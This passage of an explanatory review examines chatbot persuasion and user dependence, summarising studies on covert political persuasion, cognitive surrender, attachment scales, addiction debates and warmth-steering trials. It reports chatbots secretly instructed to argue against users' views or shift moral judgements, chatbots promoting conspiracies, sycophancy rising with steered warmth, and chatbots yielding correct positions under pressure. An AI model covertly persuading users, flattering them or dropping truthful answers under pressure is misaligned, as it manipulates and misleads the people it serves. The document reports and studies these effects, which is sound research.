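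A user who assumes that his objections can't change anything is often wrong, since the chatbots in Tang and colleagues' tests frequently gave up correct positions under pressure. But the assumption could still make a conversation less reciprocal, because a user who keeps his objections to himself gives the chatbot nothing to respond to.

### What if the chatbot has an aim of its own?

A person who follows a chatbot is also exposed to whatever its operator wants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could change people's opinions without announcing that it was trying to. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

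- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It had instructions to mention the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

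Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot, the effects were about 1 percentage point and about 21 points, respectively. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, although the more sensitive three-question scale detected a slight shift.

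The covert chatbot rarely found an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the people assigned to it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the site. The lack of opportunities explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. When the covert chatbot did mention basic income, it was also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

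The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was presumably strongest, and cancelled a planned follow-up. Most of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these people weren't randomly selected.

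Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those using the ordinary version to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Secrecy doesn't seem to explain why the persuasion was weak. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had private instructions either to praise social media or to be balanced. The version that praised it moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly set up to change their judgements. They didn't notice this purpose, but their judgements shifted substantially and had moved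 further two weeks later. The sample is small, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

In both cases, the conversation was about the subject on which the chatbot tried to change people's minds. The same is true when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner. The 1-point result is reassuring about political asides in a conversation about a holiday, but much less so for people who ask a chatbot what to do, because they raise the subject themselves.

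A chatbot can be very persuasive when it openly argues for something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters, mainly because it supplied more information more quickly. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Maier and colleagues' advisers had no such effect on donations, possibly because advising someone differs from asking them for money.

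Users may not be able to tell from how a conversation feels whether a chatbot is misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than one that argued against it. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs.

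### When is following a loss of judgement?

Psychologists distinguish two ways of using a machine to think. In *cognitive offloading*, a person hands over a narrow task but stays in charge of the problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the example of doing arithmetic on a calculator. In *cognitive surrender*, a term from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the person adopts the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own judgement.

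One way to test whether people only follow a chatbot is to have it give them bad advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave did this with 1,372 people. Participants could consult an AI while solving puzzles designed to test whether people think past their first intuition. Accurate advice improved their scores, but faulty advice made them do worse than people with no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

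Accepting an answer without checking it can be reasonable. People rarely redo a calculator's long division by hand, because checking takes time and the calculator is nearly always right. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, and they give the example of sailors who now navigate by GPS instead of the stars. Whether deference is reasonable depends on whether the adviser is as reliable as the person assumes, and whether the question has an answer that someone else can look up. Anyone can look up how much notice a tenant must give a landlord, but whether someone should forgive their brother depends partly on what they care about, and a chatbot can only learn that from them.

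Someone reading a transcript often can't tell whether a user who followed the chatbot also let it decide for them. Suppose a woman asks for a message ending her engagement, receives a draft and types "perfect". She may have decided months ago, discussed it with her sister and wanted help only with the wording. Or she may have had a bad evening and let the chatbot decide. The transcript could be the same in either case, and it wouldn't show whether she rewrote the draft before sending it, or sent it at all.

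A user who did her thinking outside the conversation can look passive, and one who has lost her own view of the matter can look satisfied. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to ask the user what she wanted before the conversation and what she thought of the decision some months later, or find out whether she would have accepted a draft that said the opposite.

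## What counts as dependence on a chatbot, and how common is it?

Depending on a chatbot can mean letting it make one's decisions, needing its comfort, being unable to do a job without it, or being unable to stop talking to it. Figures that could be taken for rates of dependence range from about 1 user in 670 to nearly 2 in 3, because researchers counted different things in different groups of people.

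### Frequent use, attachment and dependence

The people in the table are fictional.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Talking to a chatbot often | A translator opens ChatGPT forty times a day and never thinks about it on holiday |
| Practical reliance | Needing it to get things done | A baker can no longer price a wedding cake without it |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with it | A widower says goodnight to his companion chatbot and would be sorry to lose it, but he managed well enough when the app was down for a weekend |
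| Emotional dependence | A felt need for it, with distress when it is unavailable | After any row with her brother, a woman can't settle until she has talked to the chatbot, and an outage leaves her in tears |
| Problematic use | Use that is hard to control or crowds out other parts of life | A student means to stop at eleven, carries on until three and keeps missing his morning seminar |
| Addiction | A disputed label for a lasting loss of control despite serious harm | A man has lost a job over his role-play chats, and has deleted the app five times and reinstalled it each time |

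People don't necessarily move down this list in order. The woman might need only ten minutes a night, while the student might not miss any particular character if it vanished. You can't tell much about the rest from the amount of use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions.

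Separation distress is also an ambiguous sign of dependence, because people are often sad to lose something they could live without. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests worrying about people who repeatedly struggle to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, and whose distress lasts or interferes with daily life. It presents this pattern as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

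Researchers often blur these categories. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and concluded that terms such as reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, describes a study that defined addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, which would exclude the student who stays up until three unless he is also excessively attached to the chatbot.

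### What do the questionnaires measure?

Researchers have measured emotional dependence on chatbots by rewording the Affective Dependence Scale, a 2022 questionnaire about dependence on other people. The trial that accompanied OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT users included a nine-item version. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 5, and their score was the average.

One statement in a chatbot version is "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". The woman who can't settle after a row would agree with it, but the baker might too. Another, about losing access, ends "I would not be able to bear it", which is so strong that many people with a milder need would disagree. Neither statement measures whether the person's sleep, work or friendships have suffered. Researchers need a separate measure of problematic use for that, and even its items can be ambiguous, since "I become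 fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" could describe an enjoyable evening.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, set out to measure attachment. They interviewed 52 people who had emotional conversations with chatbots and turned their accounts into 51 statements. After expert review and tests on Chinese users, they kept 20. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has four parts:

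- *emotional realism*, with items such as "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me"
- *separation anxiety*, including whether the person would feel "heartbroken" if an update made the AI forget them
- *emotional investment*, such as "When the AI becomes emotional, I will try to comfort it"
- *romantic intimacy*, such as "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI"

Scores on the inventory differed clearly depending on how people described their relationship with the chatbot. Among 673 users, the average score out of 5 was 2.23 for those who saw it as a tool or assistant, 3.59 for those who saw it as a confidant, and 4.17 for those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. Of the 474 people who saw the chatbot as at least a confidant, 346 mainly used a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app.

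No item covers failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or neglected friends, so a high score doesn't mean that someone has a problem. High scorers were more likely to say that the AI made them feel optimistic or gave their life meaning (a correlation of 0.53), although people who love their chatbot would presumably praise it anyway. Agreeing with any of the 20 items raises the score, because the researchers dropped the reverse-worded items after these clustered together. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will therefore appear to have a strong bond. The figure of 474 out of 673 doesn't show how common attachment is in the population, because the researchers set quotas for each kind of relationship.

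*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also finds that some scales of "AI dependence" used in the field may mix emotional and practical dependence, while others measure strong attachment but include no indicator of dependence.

### People who call themselves dependent

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers to dependence scales with their own sense of being dependent in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on one, but even this group disagreed, on average, with the statements in the scales. The table gives the median answers to some of the items that best separated this group from the rest.

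| Statement | Range | People who felt dependent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |

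Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match people's experience. Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The participants' written answers suggest that most of them were describing practical reliance. One had "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class. Another said AI was the first thing they thought of when they had a question. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Participants who weren't emotionally dependent were right to reject statements about emotional dependence.

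This doesn't explain everything. Some participants did describe an emotional need, including one who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. The statement about relying too much also applies to practical reliance, yet its median was only 2 out of 4. Perhaps people who rely heavily on a chatbot don't think they rely on it too much, or they may accept a general label more readily than a specific failing.

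People who felt dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others used one several times a week. The groups didn't differ in how long a single session lasted.

### Signs of dependence in companion chats

Another approach is to look at what people write to the chatbot. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support. They call it *overreliance* when it becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They used 44 earlier papers to list 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, and another 69 to list 35 kinds of harm that could arise from a relationship.

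They then labelled 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out 41 others that were only role-play, since a character's declarations of love may not reflect the user's own feelings. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and a label counted if most of them accepted it.

| Behaviour | Transcripts, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 (51%) |
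| Telling it about one's private life | 35 (31%) |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 (19%) |
| Relying on it for comfort or closeness | 16 (14%) |
| Letting it judge important personal matters | 13 (11%) |
| Describing it as better or more trustworthy than people | 5 (4%) |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 (4%) |
| Struggling to stop or cut down | 1 (1%) |

The other six behaviours, such as distress when the chatbot steps out of its expected role, each appeared in two to nine transcripts. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%). Nguyen and colleagues stress that this is not a rate of dependence. The two most common behaviours are also what people do in a reciprocal conversation with a friend, when they talk about their lives and take an interest in the other person's. The 14% who relied on the chatbot for comfort or closeness are nearer to emotional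 dependence, though the label for that behaviour also covers someone who says a chat made them feel better.

The behaviours were very unevenly distributed. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the user messages that showed any of them.

Harm was much less common, appearing in 12 transcripts (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 transcripts with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. The two overlap partly by definition, because the list of harms includes "dependency", which was the harm that most often accompanied relying on the chatbot for comfort.

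Some of the other harms are debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation led her to realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, but that realisation might have done her some good. Other harms are clearer. When a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name. He said he felt it wasn't listening and that he was "completely heartbroken".

Finding just one case of someone struggling to stop doesn't show that such struggles are rare. Only 63 users' histories had usable dates, and half of those covered less than about two and a half hours. A record that short will seldom show someone repeatedly deleting an app and coming back.

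### Can software find these signs?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one set-up reached 0.70 or better, which they considered satisfactory. Every set-up failed completely on the other two, feeling less need of other people and struggling to stop. These are arguably the most worrying signs on the list, but the transcripts contained only five examples of one behaviour and a single example of the other.

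The successful detectors would make many more mistakes in practice. In the test, one message in five showed the behaviour in question, whereas in the full transcripts people relied on the chatbot for comfort or closeness in only about 14 messages per 1,000. Suppose a detector finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages:

- In 1,000 test messages, it finds 160 of the 200 real cases and raises 40 false alarms, so 80% of its flags are correct.
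- In 1,000 ordinary messages, it finds 11 of the 14 real cases and raises 49 false alarms, so 18% of its flags are correct.

The first result corresponds to an F1 score of 0.80, close to the 0.784 that the best detector achieved for this behaviour. Ordinary messages might cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers chose half of the negative examples to show other signs of overreliance. But they report the best of many combinations of model and prompt for each behaviour, which inflates the results.

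### OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most widely quoted figure. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so the estimate is closer to emotional dependence than the word "attachment" suggests.

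ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025), so 0.15% of them was more than 1.2 million people. If the rate has stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million such people.

Going by the two percentages, most of the messages these people send ChatGPT seem to show no attachment. If they sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five would show it (0.03 divided by 0.15). If they sent five times as many, about one in 25 would.

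False alarms could inflate this estimate too. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just one in every 1,000 users who had no unusual attachment, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in method can change the figures a lot. The software also can't detect people who are deeply attached but didn't express it that week. The true number could therefore be well above or below 1.2 million.

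### Most heavy users are not emotional users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows how unevenly emotional use is distributed. It followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Each had been among the mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day. For three months, software labelled their voice conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or possible dependence on the chatbot for emotional support. No human read the conversations, to protect users' privacy.

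For most labels, the majority of these users showed the sign in fewer than about 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people with at least 14 days of use changed little over time or became less emotional, while a small number became more emotional. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something else in those people's lives was responsible.

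Even these results may overstate emotional use in general. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used the voice mode. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to do so. People who called it a friend had more conversations with emotional signs, so answers to this question broadly matched behavior. The survey was optional and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the respondents may not be typical.

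### Surveys of emotional use

Seeking emotional support from a chatbot is far more common than the concerning attachment that OpenAI tried to measure. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent American surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults said they used them for companionship.

A 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States produced much higher numbers. According to Silicon Canals, at least a third reported one or more behaviours related to attachment, and 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. But the behaviours included using polite social language, and people may thank a chatbot just to be polite.

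The next table shows how much the rates depend on what researchers counted and whom they studied. It includes an analysis of Claude use in which Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people.

| Source | What was counted | Rate | Among whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe attachment | 0.08% | Conversations with Claude in one week |
| OpenAI | Potentially heightened attachment | 0.15% | ChatGPT's weekly users |
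| Surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues | Use for emotional support or advice | 10% | American adults |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Relying on the chatbot for comfort or closeness | 14% | 114 donated companion-chatbot transcripts |
| Milton and colleagues | Agreeing that one is dependent | 26% | 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots weekly |
| Survey reported by Silicon Canals | At least one behaviour related to attachment | At least 33% | 7,027 people in four countries |
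| Nguyen and colleagues | At least one of 14 behaviours | 63% | The same 114 transcripts |

None of these figures is a rate of emotional dependence in the general population. The first two probably come closest to counting serious cases, but they rely on software to judge people from their messages. The 26% comes from asking people directly, but many of them meant something closer to needing help with homework.

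### Is it an addiction?

Some researchers go further and call the most severe cases addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this case in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. According to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, they examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. They compared the posts with six components of *behavioural addiction* (addiction to an activity such as gambling), including conflict with other parts of life and relapse after trying to stop.

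Posters said that they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, that they felt anxious when they tried to quit, and that their work or studies had suffered. Some were caught up in role-play and fantasy worlds, some had become attached to the chatbot as a friend or partner, and others couldn't stop asking it questions. A person can keep asking questions for hours without feeling any affection for the chatbot. If such people have lost control of their use, attachment alone can't explain it.

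Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour the framework of behavioural addiction. They argue that intensive chatbot use could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis even though no drug is involved. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations and does not test this explanation.

Critics argue that the label turns ordinary behaviour into an illness. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues question the whole idea in their 2025 paper *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, and Milton and colleagues share the concern about borrowing symptoms from substance use. *Tolerance*, for example, means needing more and more of something, but a person who has just discovered that a chatbot can plan meals as well as write emails will also use it more each month. *Withdrawal* means distress on stopping. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some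 users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, which would fit withdrawal and the loss of a friend equally well.

The researchers selected the Reddit posts for mentioning addiction, so the posts show what people who fear they are addicted go through, but not how many users come to fear this or whether a clinician would agree with them. AI addiction is not currently a clinical diagnosis.

The two sides probably disagree less about the worst cases than about what to call them. A man who has lost a job over his chats and reinstalled the app five times needs help whether or not he is addicted. Calling him addicted suggests that, as can happen with gambling, his use would continue even if the loneliness or depression that may have started it went away. Researchers would have to follow people like him for months to find out. Most of the studies that Yan reviewed took measurements only once,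 and none provided better than moderate evidence. For now, "problematic use" is the safer term because it describes what is happening to him without assuming why.

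## Does repeated conversation make people dependent?

People who depend on chatbots use them a lot, but that doesn't show that the conversations made them dependent. Randomised trials can test this because they assign people to conditions by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the conditions. The main trials, which lasted between five days and four weeks, suggest that a chatbot's manner can make people somewhat more attached to it, but none has shown that ordinary users become dependent.

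### One trial, two abstracts

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the four-week trial that included the nine-item scale of emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), with about 109 people in each of the nine combinations. Participants talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or roughly 11 a day per person. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

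In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues stressed the effects of voice. People who used voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage was smaller among heavy users. By October the paper had a slightly different title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and a very different abstract. Fang and colleagues now reported no significant effect of any condition they had assigned, and emphasised that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

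The revised version is rightly more cautious. The earlier claim about heavy use combined the effect of voice, which the researchers had assigned, with time spent, which participants had chosen. Voice might draw different people into heavy use than text does, so the heavy users in the two groups may not have been comparable.

The trial could have missed a small effect even though it found no significant one. Each mode had about 327 people. By rough arithmetic, a comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but would miss a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation about three times in four. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a month with ChatGPT leaves people more dependent than a month without it.

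### Why heavy use doesn't prove the point

Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so the result about heavier users doesn't establish that chatbots cause dependence. Suppose a woman's partner moves out in the second week of the study. She starts talking to the chatbot for half an hour every night, and on the last day she reports that she is lonely and would hate to lose it. The separation may have caused both the long conversations and the bad scores. Adjusting for her scores on day one wouldn't solve this, because they were recorded before her partner left.

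Dependence could also cause heavier use, since somebody who needs a chatbot will talk to it more. Part of the link between heavy use and problematic use comes from the definition of problematic use, because use that is hard to control tends to be heavy.

None of this shows that long conversations are harmless. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for forty. The revised abstract also reports that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it. This doesn't show that trust or attraction caused the dependence, since some of them may have trusted the chatbot because they were already attached to it.

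### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how much *relationship-seeking* a chatbot showed each participant. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion, the chatbot's disclosures about itself and signs of investment in the user. They controlled the amount with a *steering vector*.

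A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces a word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant reply to the same message. They then had a computer search for a single list of numbers, *v*, to add at one of the middle layers. Adding *v* had to make the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it had to make the distant ones more likely. During a conversation, the software makes this adjustment:

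> steered numbers = original numbers + λ × v

Here λ (lambda) is the dose. Suppose the original numbers are (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) and *v* is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). A dose of +0.5 gives (0.4, −0.4, 0.7), and a dose of −0.5 gives (0.0, −0.6, 1.3). The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. At a dose of zero, the model behaves normally.

This method allows small, even steps and makes it hard for users to change the model's style. Kirk and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through the conversation. Models that followed a written persona description moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

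The vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but its warmer chatbots probably still agreed with people more. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from this greater agreement.

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which of five doses each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with the same kinds of chatbot and answered a survey about a month later.

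### Liking less, wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a slot machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar separation in people's use of chatbots.

The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the two positive doses ("warm") with the two negative ones ("cold") on scales from 0 to 100.

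| Measure | Warm minus cold, in points | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, and faster at higher ones |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, and faster at higher ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

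The gap between the warm and cold chatbots' ratings for how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4, and slightly more than half of that change came from people growing to like the cold chatbots. Ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month, while ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attachment should show at that point, but participants were also finishing a paid study that 93.2% of them said they had enjoyed, and some of the sadness may have been about that. The study's ending does less to explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots, since both groups were losing the same study and the same pay.

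Excitement also fades in a good friendship while attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues argue that these relationships with chatbots were different because people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

Other trials have found the opposite, that people can feel more understood by a chatbot or closer to it over time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People using the sycophantic and neutral versions felt slightly more understood over time. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session. The difference may be due to the models or the topics,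 since half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were debating policy.

The topic of conversation also affected attachment. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This seems to conflict with the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which the kind of conversation had no significant effect on dependence.

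However, the two trials measured different things. Kirk and colleagues' reliance score combined people's desire to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and their use of its information or advice. Both are likely to be higher after people talk about their own lives than after they debate policy. Separation distress is closer to what the dependence scale measures, and Kirk and colleagues don't list it among the outcomes that personal conversations increased.

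### How much warmth has the largest effect?

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that shows too much emotion or describes a life it never had may put people off, as Day did when it claimed to have eaten leftover pizza.

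The researchers tested only five doses, so they can't say exactly where the peak lies. Its rough position still matters because ordinary products seem to be close to it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. If the trend has continued, typical models in late 2026 are near or past the level that produced the most attachment.

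More capable chatbots may not have the same effect on people as the one in the trial. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024 that was far smaller than the leading models even then. A more capable chatbot with the same manner might hold people's interest for longer. It might also be so useful that its manner matters less.

### Who said goodbye?

Questionnaires only show what people say they feel, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave immediately or spend extra time, for no extra pay, saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they reported more separation distress, averaging 65.6 points compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately.

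People can also say goodbye to a chatbot out of politeness. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold chatbots. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

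In the single-session study, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies that roughly 28% of people said it. If that many people say goodbye to a chatbot they have used only once, politeness probably accounts for much of the 44%.

The extra goodbyes after a month may reflect growing attachment, but people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month might also have been fonder of chatbots to begin with. Kirk and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't assign people to the two studies at random. The comparisons between doses within each study don't have this problem.

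### What does "one in 23" mean?

Averages can hide people who react strongly, so the researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat rising wanting with falling liking as a possible sign of dependency. This profile applied to 23.0% of people and was more common with warm chatbots. They express the difference as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. Here it is the number of people who would have to use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for one more person to show the profile:

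> number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (rate with warm chatbots − rate with cold chatbots)

Kirk and colleagues' figures imply that about 25% of people showed the profile with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The difference before rounding is about 4.3 percentage points, or roughly one extra person in every 23. The gap is wider between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot (about 27%) and people who discussed policy with a cold one (about 18%), at roughly one extra person in every 11.

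Of every 100 people who used a warm chatbot, 25 showed the profile, but about 21 of them would probably have shown it even with a chatbot designed to keep its distance. Warmth therefore explains only about 4 of the 25 cases.

The profile isn't a diagnosis either. It depends on the direction of change, not the amount, so it could include someone whose sadness rose from 3 points to 6 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 78. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants had tried to stop, lost sleep or neglected their friends, and four weeks of short, scheduled conversations would have given participants little opportunity to do any of these.

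In this trial, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to psychosocial health, which Kirk and colleagues measured with scales of depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant effect on social health after 21 days.

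Kirk and colleagues are most concerned about displacement, in which people keep spending time on something that doesn't benefit them and give up things that would. The results are compatible with displacement but don't show it. A month may be too short for neglected friendships or hobbies to affect someone's health, and a sample of the general population contains few of the people most at risk.

### Does memory deepen the bond?

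So far, the trials give little support to the idea that a chatbot that remembers its user is more likely to create dependence than one that starts fresh each day.

For half of Kirk and colleagues' participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the chatbot received the summaries in later sessions. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, these participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the group without memory. Memory didn't make the chatbot significantly more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on psychosocial health. However, participants whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points) and were slightly more likely to say that AI systems seem conscious (by 4.5 points).

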